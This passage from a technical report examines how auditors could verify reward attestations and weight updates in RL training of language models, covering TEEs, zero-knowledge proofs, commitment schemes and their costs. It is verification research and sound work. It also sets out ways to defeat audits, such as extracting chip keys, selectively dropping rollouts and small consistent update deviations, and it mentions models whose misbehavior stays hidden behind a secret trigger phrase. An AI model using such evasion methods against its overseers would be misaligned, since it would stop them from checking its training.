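That answer is reasonable for the technology's original purpose. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine wants protection from other customers, intruders and curious employees of the cloud company. The cloud company itself employs guards, has a reputation to protect, and gains little by opening its own servers to spy on one customer.

With reward attestation, the party under suspicion often owns the machine. A large developer that trains in its own data centre can give its engineers as much time with a server as they need. An anonymous worker who grades rollouts at home can also spend as long as they need with their machine. Targon's *Intel Whitepaper* describes a commercial network that rents out confidential virtual machines. Its many providers operate the hardware themselves, so they have similar access.

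Extracting the key from a single chip may be enough to falsify rewards. The chip's owner could then use any number of ordinary computers to sign reports for a grader that never ran. To the auditor, these reports would be valid and appear to come from a genuine chip until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the key. Someone who expected to falsify rewards throughout a long training run could justify considerable effort to extract a key.

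The developer can reduce this risk by having someone else host the grader. Grading requires far less hardware than training, so the developer could rent a protected machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the result and send the rollouts there. Sending 8,192 rollouts of 40,000 characters each would mean transferring about 330 megabytes per round. The auditor would also need evidence of the chip's location, since a report only identifies the chip. If the grader has to stay on the developer's premises, the auditor could seal the machine and inspect it without warning.

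Recomputing a random sample of rewards is a useful addition to trusted hardware, because a wrong reward with a valid receipt would be evidence of tampering or a faulty grader.

### Dependence on a few chip makers

The main argument for TEEs is that they are fast and already exist. Gloria Z writes that zero-knowledge proofs, by contrast, slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. She also notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs in products that process private data with AI, so the companies have a commercial reason to make the technology work and to let outsiders check it. Governments could build on these products and wouldn't have to persuade companies to install something new.

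Peigné and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the hardware designs, and argue that an international agreement on AI can't rest on trust in any single firm's supply chain. Liao and colleagues similarly distinguish their proofs from methods that depend on a hardware vendor. A government that doubts another country's rewards may also doubt a chip maker based there, because the other government might be able to force the company to certify a false key.

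New hardware wouldn't solve this soon. Peigné and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. Open designs would reduce the dependence on a few firms but take longer, because countries would have to agree on them. The group's own alternative, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, would need about three years to reach a deployable proof of concept and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

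Gloria Z, who favours TEEs, also thinks their biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. Both sides therefore see the same weakness but disagree about how much it matters, which depends on who is checking. A company that buys reward-model scores probably runs its own models on NVIDIA's GPUs and already trusts NVIDIA with more than a score. The objection is much stronger for two rival states.

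For graders that run tests, a developer could depend less on any one chipmaker by computing each reward on both an Intel and an AMD processor and requiring the two receipts to match. A forger would then have to defeat both products, though the attacks of 2025 affected both companies. This is harder for reward models, because NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that developers would use, and another company's GPU might round the scores differently.

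## Linking attested rewards to the weight update

A developer could attest honestly to every reward in a log and then train the model on different rewards. Even with the right rewards, the training system has to select rollouts, compute advantages, weight each token, calculate a gradient and run an optimiser. A change to any of these steps alters what the model learns, and valid reward attestations would not expose it.

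### From a reward to a new weight

After selecting the rollouts, the training system turns their rewards into advantages. It then compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which A is the advantage:

> ratio = current probability / probability at generation
>
> token's objective = the smaller of (ratio × A) and (limited ratio × A)

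The limited ratio stays within a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 40% when it wrote it and now gives it 50%, so the ratio is 1.25. If the token belongs to a correct rollout with an advantage of +1.73, the smaller value is 1.2 × 1.73. Small changes to the weights don't affect this value, so training stops reinforcing the token. If the token belongs to a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.58, the smaller value is 1.25 × −0.58, and training keeps discouraging it.

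A false record of the original probability can therefore change the update. If the record gave 45% instead of 40%, the ratio would be 1.11, and training would keep reinforcing the token in the correct rollout. The auditor also needs to know how many updates the developer makes per round of rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO as making only one, so the ratio is 1 and the limits have no effect. DeepSeek made sixteen updates per round when training R1.

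The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. An optimiser turns it into an actual change. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (*m*) and one of its square (*v*). Leaving out some smaller terms, the rule is:

> change in weight = −learning rate × m / √v

An engineer who secretly divided every *v* by 100 would make the next step about ten times as large, even if the rewards and gradient were genuine. The averages also spread a reward's influence over time. If *m* keeps 90% of its old value at each step, only about half of a gradient's total effect on *m* occurs within seven steps. Evidence about one update therefore has to include the optimiser's state before and after it.

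| Step | What a dishonest trainer could change | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Drop inconvenient rollouts | A commitment to every rollout and to the selection rule |
| Advantages | Regroup rewards or use another formula | The formula and all rewards in each group |
| Ratios | Misreport the original probabilities | The policy version that wrote each token |
| Gradient | Train on another batch | A proof or a rerun of the computation |
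| Optimiser | Alter the averages or the learning rate | Commitments to the optimiser's state and settings |

The simplest safeguard is for the training program to check the grader's signature on each reward and reject any reward without a valid one. This prevents accidental mix-ups and stops an intruder who can only alter data on its way to the trainer. The check doesn't convince an outsider, because the developer controls the training program and could remove it. Running the training program in a TEE would help, but it has the same weaknesses as running a grader in one. An auditor who has the weights and all the inputs could also verify the weight update by rerunning it, provided the software is reproducible.

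### How missing rollouts change what the model learns

Suppose a policy model writes 16 answers to a programming problem. Eight use a certain company's code library and eight don't, and four of each kind are correct. The developer wants the model to use the library, so it keeps only the four correct answers that use it and the four wrong answers that don't.

| Type of answer | Advantages with all 16 | Advantages with the chosen 8 |
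|---|---|---|
| Correct, with library | Four at +1 | Four at +1 |
| Wrong, with library | Four at −1 | Dropped |
| Correct, without library | Four at +1 | Dropped |
| Wrong, without library | Four at −1 | Four at −1 |
| Total for answers with the library | 0 | +4 |
| Total for answers without it | 0 | −4 |

Training on all 16 answers does not push the model toward or away from the library overall. Training on the chosen eight reinforces every answer that uses the library and discourages every answer that doesn't. Each of the eight rewards is valid, and in the log the problem looks like an ordinary one that the model solves half the time. Selecting answers this way could promote any trait that varies between them.

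An auditor can't treat every missing rollout as fraud, because honest developers drop them too. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these give advantages of zero, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes. Training systems may also lose rollouts in crashes or reject those that run too long. To show that it used only declared rules, the developer can commit to all the rollouts before selecting any:

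1. Before the step, the developer publishes the selection rule, commits to the prompts and the policy model's weights, and assigns a numbered slot to each planned rollout.
2. A public source of randomness then determines the seed for each slot.
3. The developer generates the rollouts and publishes a Merkle root with one entry per slot. If a rollout crashes, its entry records the failure.
4. The grader attests to a reward for every slot that contains an answer.
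5. The training system applies the selection rule, and an auditor repeats the selection on the committed list.

In the example, all 16 answers would be on the list, and the auditor would see that no declared rule allowed the developer to drop those eight. If a rule such as DAPO's leaves a batch too small, the developer should fill it with the next prompts in a published order.

Committing to answers before selecting among them works only if the seeds are fixed. Otherwise, a developer who has the grader could generate and score extra answers in private, then commit only to the ones it likes. With fixed seeds and reproducible software, each slot has only one possible answer, and the auditor can regenerate a few slots to check. A developer could still report a crash whenever it disliked an answer, so the rules should require it to retry a failed slot with the same seed.

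### MathLedger: logging results before learning from them

*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a prototype that makes logging part of the training loop. Each proof attempt results in a pass, a fail or an abstention, which means the system reached no decision within its limits. The system puts accepted results into blocks, each with a Merkle root, and combines each root with the hash of the log so far, so altering an old block would change every later hash. The intended design records each outcome before it can affect the policy.

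MathLedger also keeps evidence of failed attempts, abstentions and blocked updates. It fixes the rules for each run in advance, so an auditor can check which rule blocked an update. Such a record would help expose missing rollouts. However, MathLedger stores failures outside its main ledger and learns only from the fact that they failed. GRPO also trains on the text of wrong answers, so a log for GRPO would have to treat them the same way as correct ones.

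The experiments Abdullah reported in January 2026 tested the record-keeping, not whether the system can learn. They used synthetic data and an artificial grader in place of Lean, and the audit covered 100 blocks. The measured success rate fluctuated whether learning was on or off, and no run met the limit on variance. Abdullah does not claim that the method converges.

The prototype also ran in "shadow mode", recording failed checks but letting everything continue, so the experiments don't show that the log can control what the model learns from. Abdullah assumes an operator who may make mistakes but doesn't cheat. If the operator were dishonest, an auditor would also need evidence that the new policy resulted from the logged outcomes.

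### Proving the update itself

A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence without revealing the weights. It has to cover the forward pass, in which the model processes the text, the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and the optimiser. The sumcheck and lookup methods used for reward models also work for the backward pass, because it consists mainly of matrix products. If a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W, and G is the gradient for the result, then:

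> gradient for W = Xᵀ × G
>
> gradient for X = G × Wᵀ

The raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second, using batches of 64 images. Its method focuses on ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The prover commits to each number's absolute value and to a sign, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. For −3, these are 3 and 0. Multiplying them gives ReLU's output, 0, and multiplying the incoming gradient by the sign gives the outgoing gradient, also 0. With these commitments, the prover doesn't have to follow the order of the layers,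 so it can stack similar matrix products from many layers and training steps and prove them together, which keeps the proof short.

Kaizen (2024) also combines many steps into one proof. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the proof for each step also shows that the proof for the previous step was valid. The verifier therefore need only check the latest proof, however long the training run was. Peng and colleagues add that the design is meant for training with small batches.

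For large language models, researchers have reduced the work by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for it. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved single LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one training example per step. On an A100 GPU, proving took 122 to 249 seconds, and committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

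In the VeriLoRA paper, an ordinary training step for the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, while the proof and commitment together took 278 seconds, about 310 times as long. The paper describes its proofs as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, which is a larger gap than these figures suggest.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects LoRA steps into a complete run. The trainer commits to the dataset, proves that each batch follows the declared sampling method, and proves the AdamW update. A chain of hashes links each version of the weights to the next. The paper reports that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, and that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify.

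| System | What it trained | Reported proving time per step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Image network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA matrices for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, plus commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

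Kaizen's time comes from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems differ too much to rank directly. Verifiable Fine-Tuning is several times faster than VeriLoRA even though its default batch has 64 examples rather than one, so an independent test of its figures would be valuable.

Its proof also accepts any update within a set tolerance of the exact one. A dishonest trainer could deviate slightly in the same direction at every step, and one pass through the larger of its two main datasets takes about 3,000 steps.

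### What a reinforcement-learning proof would add

All four of these systems train a network to reproduce given answers, and none proves the computation of a reinforcement-learning loss. Akgül and colleagues sketch an extension to DPO and ORPO, which learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but these methods don't use a grader's reward for each new rollout.

The missing computation may be fairly small. As Liang and colleagues point out, methods such as PPO and GRPO change the objective at the end but leave the language model's own computation as it was. For a single token, the difference is:

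> supervised learning: ∇ln p(token)
>
> GRPO: A × ratio × ∇ln p(token), or zero where the limit applies

Here ∇ln *p*(token) is the change in weights that makes the token more likely. Provers for supervised training already cover this part. For GRPO, they would also have to prove the advantage, the ratio and the limit, which take only a few operations per token.

Proving the original probability requires another forward pass with the older weights. Some methods also compare the policy model with a frozen reference model, which adds one more forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic and a backward pass takes two, these two extra passes would raise the total from three units to five.

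The proof would also have to take its batch from the committed rollouts, which don't exist when training starts. The hash chain in Verifiable Fine-Tuning has a suitable place for this link:

> new hash = hash(old hash, hash of the update, learning rate, batch information)

The developer could include the Merkle root of the attested rewards in the batch information. The proof of the update would then check each reward against that root. This would prevent the developer from attesting to one list of rewards and training on another.

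### Checking random steps of a long run

Proving every step would be too slow for the largest models. Peigné and colleagues propose that developers commit to the whole computation but prove only the parts that an auditor selects. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the data and the initial weights. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices that the auditor trusts also hash the traffic between machines. Without this independent observation, the developer could invent consistent commitments for a training run that never happened.

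When the auditor selects a step, the developer reloads the weights from that point, repeats the computation and supplies the requested values. A zkVM proves that these values match the earlier commitments and follow from one another under the GPU's rounding rules. The model therefore does not need to be converted to whole numbers, but the usual random test for matrix products fails because rounding makes the two sides of the test differ even when the computation is correct. The zkVM instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a product. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

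The developer needs the weights for any step the auditor might select. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights for 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. To cover the whole run, the developer must either keep the weights from every step or be able to recreate them exactly from an earlier checkpoint.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs. The estimate is for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the overhead comes from making the GPUs' results reproducible. They measured this part at 1.6% to 8.2%, but only on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Hashing added 1.6% to 3.3% with their test software, and they estimate that better software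 would reduce this to 0.5% to 1.5%.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the hardest part, a proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. zkDL and VeriLoRA prove the backward pass only in whole numbers. Peigné and colleagues call the missing proof the riskiest item on their list and say that failure would require a new design.

Reinforcement learning is another of their 13 open problems. Covering it would require adding commitments to the random seeds and any reference model, proof that each rollout follows from its seed, and checks on the rewards and ratio limits. They recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, because a reward model would need evidence about its own training.

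The random checks would also need to change. If a developer replaced one of the 512 rewards in a step, every later calculation would still follow correctly from the false reward, so checking random entries from the large matrices would not detect the replacement. The auditor should instead check all 512 rewards and their advantages. With rule-based rewards, it could do this at every step and use random checks only for the matrices. If it fully checked 10 steps in a run of 10,000, it would have a 99.9% chance of missing a single falsified step.

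Observing the network could be especially useful when separate machines generate, grade and train on the rollouts. The auditor's devices could confirm that the rewards arriving at the training machines match the attested ones. They would not capture data that moves between GPUs inside one machine.

Some discrepancies would have innocent causes. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would include about 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. A dishonest developer could try to pass off tampering as one of these errors, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

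### Rollouts that span several model versions

In asynchronous training, such as INTELLECT-3's, one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy model, so a token's ratio depends on which version generated it. Suppose version 40 gives a token a probability of 30%, version 43 gives it 36%, and the current version gives it 42%. The ratio is 1.4 if version 40 generated the token, but about 1.17 if version 43 did. With a positive advantage and an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, training ignores the token if it came from version 40 and reinforces it if it came from version 43.

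To check the original probabilities, the auditor would need the weights of every model version involved and a record of which version generated each token. To reproduce the rollout, the auditor would also need to know the exact token at which each new version took over, which depends on how fast the machines were running.

Selection also becomes harder to check. If each batch consists of the rollouts that finish first, a developer could exclude an unwanted answer by delaying it until it was too old to use. Numbered slots would limit this, because every rollout that starts would have to appear either in a batch or in a list of discarded rollouts that gives a reason for each. An auditor could then look for traits that are unusually common among the discarded rollouts. Long answers take more time to finish, so a difference in length alone would not be evidence of cheating.

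### Testing the finished model instead

An auditor who cares only about the result may not need to check the training. In zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the auditor and developer first agree on a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text. The developer then commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. The developer proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

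Liang and colleagues report that proving took 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Committing to the smaller models took 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer has to do this only once per model. Verification took less than half a second.

The researchers measured separate operations on artificial data of the right dimensions, estimated some times from other measurements, and added up the results. The totals are therefore not timings of complete proofs on real models. The researchers describe zkLLMPoT as more efficient than earlier proofs of training, but it proves a much narrower claim because it leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser.

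Such a proof can replace evidence about training when the claim concerns only the finished model, such as a claim that it predicts medical texts better than an earlier version. It could also reveal some effects of bad rewards. An auditor who suspected that training had taught the model to load a malicious code library could measure how likely the model is to write the line that loads it. But the auditor has to know what to look for. If the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, tests without that phrase are unlikely to expose the misbehavior.

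The basic method scores texts that the auditor supplies. To prove how often the model solves new problems, the developer would also have to prove how the model generated its answers and how a grader scored them. For a model offered as a service, the auditor would need separate evidence that customers receive the committed version.

A model's score doesn't show how the developer trained it. Two models could get the same score even if graders saw the chain of thought during the training of only one of them. To find out what the graders saw, which rollouts the developer dropped or which rewards changed the weights, an auditor still needs records from the training run.

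## What attestation costs at the scale of a training run

Evidence that is practical to produce for one reward may be impractical for a whole run. This section uses an example run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Each step has 8,192 rewards, as many as one round of DeepSeek-R1's rollouts, and the run has 8,192,000. The totals that follow are calculated, mostly by multiplying a published measurement by the number of rewards, so they are rough.

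Documented runs are similar in size. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on 4,096 rollouts per step, and each step took about 1,500 seconds on 480 GPUs. At that pace, 8,192,000 rollouts would take 35 days and 400,000 GPU-hours. The illustrative run has twice as many rollouts per step, so the delay estimates below assume 3,000 seconds per step.

### A proof for every reward

For an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 512-token answers, VRMaaS took 206.1 seconds to prove each score. The test machine would take about 53 years to prove all 8,192,000 scores. Finishing within the 35-day run would require 563 machines. Proving a random 1% sample would take one machine about half a year, or six machines about the length of the run.

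Checking the proofs is slow too. Liao and colleagues measured 4.14 to 5.11 seconds per proof for this model, so one worker would need 13 to 16 months to check them all.

An auditor who has the reward model's weights could recompute every score in about a fiftieth of the time it takes to check the proofs. Ong and colleagues measured 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model to process a finished answer. At that speed, one GPU would rescore the whole run in 7.7 days, and an 8-billion-parameter model should take less time.

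The proofs are worth producing only if there is no auditor whom all sides trust with the weights. They let any number of outsiders check the same score, years later if necessary, and they rule out disputes about rounding. But each VRMaaS proof leaks a little about the weights to whoever checks it, and even a 1% sample of this run would contain 81,920 proofs, over four times the number that Solberg estimated would reveal a whole model in his system.

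The 53-year figure is for one prototype, and such figures change quickly. An earlier version of VRMaaS took 5,542 seconds for a 1,024-token answer, which would have put the total at about 1,400 years. FlashProve, the fastest weight-hiding prover described earlier, took 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens. If someone adapted it to reward models, and its proving time fell in proportion to the length of the text, one H100 GPU could prove all the scores in about 1.2 years, and thirteen could do it in 35 days.

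Proofs may already be affordable for simple grading programs. By the earlier zkVM estimates, four GPUs could prove a small compiled answer checker for every rollout in under three days, for about $130. Proving a test suite that runs for two seconds would take 13 years on the same GPUs and cost about $230,000. These estimates rely on the developers' headline speeds. If each proof took 120 seconds, as in the MIT project on Lean, even the small checks would take 31 years on one machine.

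### Cheaper checks

Rerunning the answer checker takes 2.3 hours on one processor core. Rerunning two-second test suites would take 190 days on one core, but a little over an hour at the scale of INTELLECT-3, which ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once.

Activation fingerprints of the policy model take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or 34 gigabytes for the run. They help show where a rollout came from but not whether its reward is correct, so they supplement the other methods. Ong and colleagues found that producing them takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, or almost 13 days of computation for the run. INTELLECT-2 produced them on CPUs while the GPUs were generating text, which slowed the workers by only about 1%.

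Storing the policy model takes far more space than storing the fingerprints. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2, storing the weights from each of 1,000 steps would take 62 terabytes. A validator working during the run needs only the recent versions. The servers that distributed INTELLECT-2's weights kept the last five, which would take 310 gigabytes.

Trusted hardware adds little GPU time to grading. If it slowed the reward model by 20%, scoring would take 9.2 GPU-days instead of 7.7. Signed receipts of up to a kilobyte each would take up at most 8 gigabytes of storage.

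The table compares the methods for 512-token rollouts. Every method also requires the developer to keep the rollouts, which take about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

| Method | Extra compute | Extra storage | Delay per step | What stays private | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a simple answer checker | 2.3 hours, one core | Almost none | 8 seconds | Nothing, from whoever reruns it | Nobody, if one reruns it oneself |
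| Rerun the reward model | 7.7 days, one GPU | 16 GB for its weights | 11 minutes, one GPU | Weights, from all but the auditor | The auditor |
| VRMaaS proof of every score | 53 years, one machine | At least 460 GB | 50 minutes on 563 machines | Weights, though only partly from auditors | Whoever created the proof system's public parameters |
| VRMaaS proof of 1% | 195 days, one machine | At least 4.6 GB | 48 minutes on six machines | As above | As above, for the sampled scores |
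| Fingerprints of the policy model | About 1% slower generation, plus checking | 34 GB, plus policy versions | About a minute for a sample in INTELLECT-2 | Policy weights, from all but the validator | The validator |
| Trusted hardware | Up to about 1.5 GPU-days | Up to 8 GB | Almost none | Weights and rollouts | The chip maker and whoever has the machine |

The storage figures for VRMaaS assume 56 kilobytes per score, the package size that Liao and colleagues report. The complete evidence may be much larger, since their earlier version used about 25 megabytes of an auditor's memory per proof.

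### When the proof arrives after the update

Training needs a step's rewards before it can update the weights, so delay matters as well as cost. A single VRMaaS proof takes less than four minutes, which is short compared with a 50-minute step, but proofs have to wait for a free machine. A 1% sample adds 82 proofs to the queue at each step, and one machine needs 4.7 hours to produce them. The queue would therefore keep growing, and the last proof would arrive more than five months after training ended. Six machines would finish each step's sample just before the next one arrived.

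Waiting an extra step for proofs needn't leave the GPUs idle, because asynchronous systems already learn from rollouts that are a few steps old. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, a lag of up to four steps did not reduce its rewards. They suggest that a lag of four or five steps could hide the time needed for validation, among other things. In the illustrative run, a four-step lag would allow 3 hours and 20 minutes.

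The developer could therefore hold each batch until its sample of proofs has passed. If a proof failed, the batch would never be used to update the weights. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer likewise read only files that the validators had accepted. However, the test of longer lags used mathematics problems and a context of only 2,048 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long tasks with tools.

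If the proofs take longer than that, the developer has to accept rewards provisionally. Liao and colleagues propose provisional acceptance for non-critical uses. It is riskier in training, because every later step builds on the update made with those rewards.

Suppose a reward at step 400 is false, and its proof fails ten hours later, when training has completed step 412. The grader may have scored the later rollouts correctly, but they came from a policy model that had learned from the false reward. To remove that reward's influence, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before step 400 and generate new rollouts. If the developer saves a checkpoint every ten steps, it has to repeat 22 steps, starting from the checkpoint after step 390. At INTELLECT-3's rate, that would take 8,800 GPU-hours, about 2% of the run.

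A checkpoint for this purpose must include the optimiser's state. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the weights and the optimiser's two running averages take about 384 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The developer would need to keep enough checkpoints to cover the longest possible delay.

Discarding 22 steps because of one honest grading error would usually be excessive. It may be justified after deliberate fraud, because each false reward found in a 1% sample suggests about a hundred in all, and the auditor can't tell from the sample where the others are. A reasonable rule might be to record isolated errors and continue, but to discard the affected checkpoints after a forgery or a pattern of failures.

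The developer should commit to this rule before training, because a developer who disliked what the model had learned could plant a false reward, report it to trigger a rollback, and repeat the steps hoping for a better result. Keeping the discarded steps in the log and reusing the same random seeds would make this harder.

The developer should also wait for the last proofs before releasing the finished model. If a reward turned out to be false after release, the developer would have to recall a model that people were already using.

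### Longer rollouts and slower graders

Reasoning models often write far more than 512 tokens. INTELLECT-2's main run gave the model targets of 2,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, averaging 6,000. INTELLECT-3 allowed up to 65,536 tokens per rollout. These figures are targets and a limit, not measured averages, but they indicate the range. The times below are for one machine or GPU.

| Tokens per rollout | VRMaaS proof of every score | FlashProve, if adapted | Rerunning the reward model | Fingerprints |
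|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 53 years | 1.2 years | 7.7 days | 34 GB |
| 6,000 | 630 years | 14 years | 90 days | 400 GB |
| 65,536 | 6,800 years | 150 years | 2.7 years | 4.3 TB |

The last two rows are extrapolations that assume computing time grows in proportion to text length. In most models, attention work grows faster than that, so the times for rerunning the reward model are probably too low. No VRMaaS measurement goes beyond 1,024 tokens, and the extrapolated VRMaaS times may be too high, because binding the weights takes most of the time at 512 tokens and that time grows more slowly than text length.

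Even if every rollout reached 65,536 tokens, rerunning the reward model would take about 24,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the estimate for INTELLECT-3's training. By the same proportional scaling, VRMaaS proofs for 6,000-token rollouts would take about 5.5 million machine-hours, almost 14 times the training estimate.

These figures apply when the grader reads the whole rollout, which many graders don't. In INTELLECT-3's web-research tasks, the model could search and open pages many times, but its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Regrading that answer can be quick, but repeating the search may be impossible because the web changes. An auditor who wants to check the rollout as well as the reward would need saved copies of everything the tools returned.

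Software tasks are slower to grade. INTELLECT-3 could take up to 200 turns to fix a fault in a code repository, and the grader then ran the repository's tests. An auditor doesn't have to repeat those turns to check the reward, but does need the final files and the right software image. Prime Intellect hosted more than 20,000 images for these tasks.

Suppose the tests take five minutes on one core. Rerunning them for all 8,192,000 rollouts would take about 680,000 core-hours, and a 1% sample would take 6,800. A zkVM proof of one test run would take four GPUs about two hours and cost $4, so proving the 1% sample would cost about $340,000. For long test suites, trusted hardware or a rerun is therefore far more practical than a proof.

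Attestation takes even more compute when graders write judgements. Suppose an 80-billion-parameter grader reads a 6,000-token rollout and writes 2,000 tokens about it. It has ten times as many parameters as the original reward model and processes about 16 times as many tokens. Running it once over each finished judgement would take about 29,000 GPU-hours for the whole training run, and generating the judgements again would take longer.

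Developers can reduce this cost by using the large grader only when a simple one isn't enough. For mathematics, INTELLECT-3 first used a rule to compare each answer with the known solution. A 7-billion-parameter model then rechecked only the answers that the rule marked wrong. If half the answers fail the rule, the second grader has to judge 4.1 million answers instead of 8.2 million. The evidence then has to show which grader decided each reward, and that the developer sent the second grader the answers that failed the rule.

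The count of 8,192,000 rewards may be too low, because it includes only those that reach training. INTELLECT-2 kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch from groups whose rollouts did not all receive the same reward. If a run discards half its groups this way, the graders produce 16.4 million rewards, and checking all of them doubles every total above.

### Proving a sample and signing the rest

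If the reward model has to stay secret, a developer could combine trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs. The hardware computes and signs every reward, and the developer publishes a Merkle root for each step. Public randomness then selects 82 of the step's 8,192 rewards, and the developer proves that those were computed correctly. As calculated above, the proving would fully occupy six VRMaaS machines.

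The hardware should stop anyone from signing a false reward, unless an attacker has defeated it, for example by extracting a chip's key. In that case, only the sample offers protection. Let *c* be the probability that an attacker can defeat the hardware, and *F* the number of false rewards the attacker wants to insert. With a 1% sample:

> chance of undetected fraud = c × 0.99ᶠ, where the exponent is F

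The table assumes that *c* is 5%. The last column counts fraud that the hardware prevents as well as fraud that the sample exposes.

| False rewards in the run | Detected by the sample if the hardware is defeated | Prevented or detected overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The 5% is only an illustration. It could be much too low for a developer that owns the machine and has months to work on it, so an auditor who suspects the developer should use the middle column. The scheme is weakest against a small attack by someone who can forge signatures. Proving 5% of the rewards would raise the chance of detecting an attack with 100 false rewards to 99.4%, but would take 29 machines.

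The signed and proved scores have to match, so this design also requires the trusted hardware to run the whole-number version of the reward model that the proof covers. In the VRMaaS prototype, this pass alone takes 11.1 seconds per reward. All 8,192,000 rewards would take 2.9 years on one machine, so keeping up with training would require 31 machines, about five times as many as the sample's proofs require. Better software could probably make the pass much faster. Until then, the developer would have to pay for those machines or train on the ordinary score and allow a tolerance between the signed and proved scores, with the risk of manipulation described earlier.

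If one auditor may see the weights, a simpler design is better. The auditor reruns the reward model on every rollout, which takes about a week on one GPU at 512 tokens and leaves no sampling error. When the auditor's score and the developer's differ by more than rounding can explain, the developer has to produce a proof for that reward. Liao and colleagues suggest using their proofs for such disputes. Each proof would take a few minutes to produce, and outsiders could see who was right without seeing the weights. They would still have to trust the auditor to report every discrepancy, because the auditor could collude with the developer and raise no disputes.
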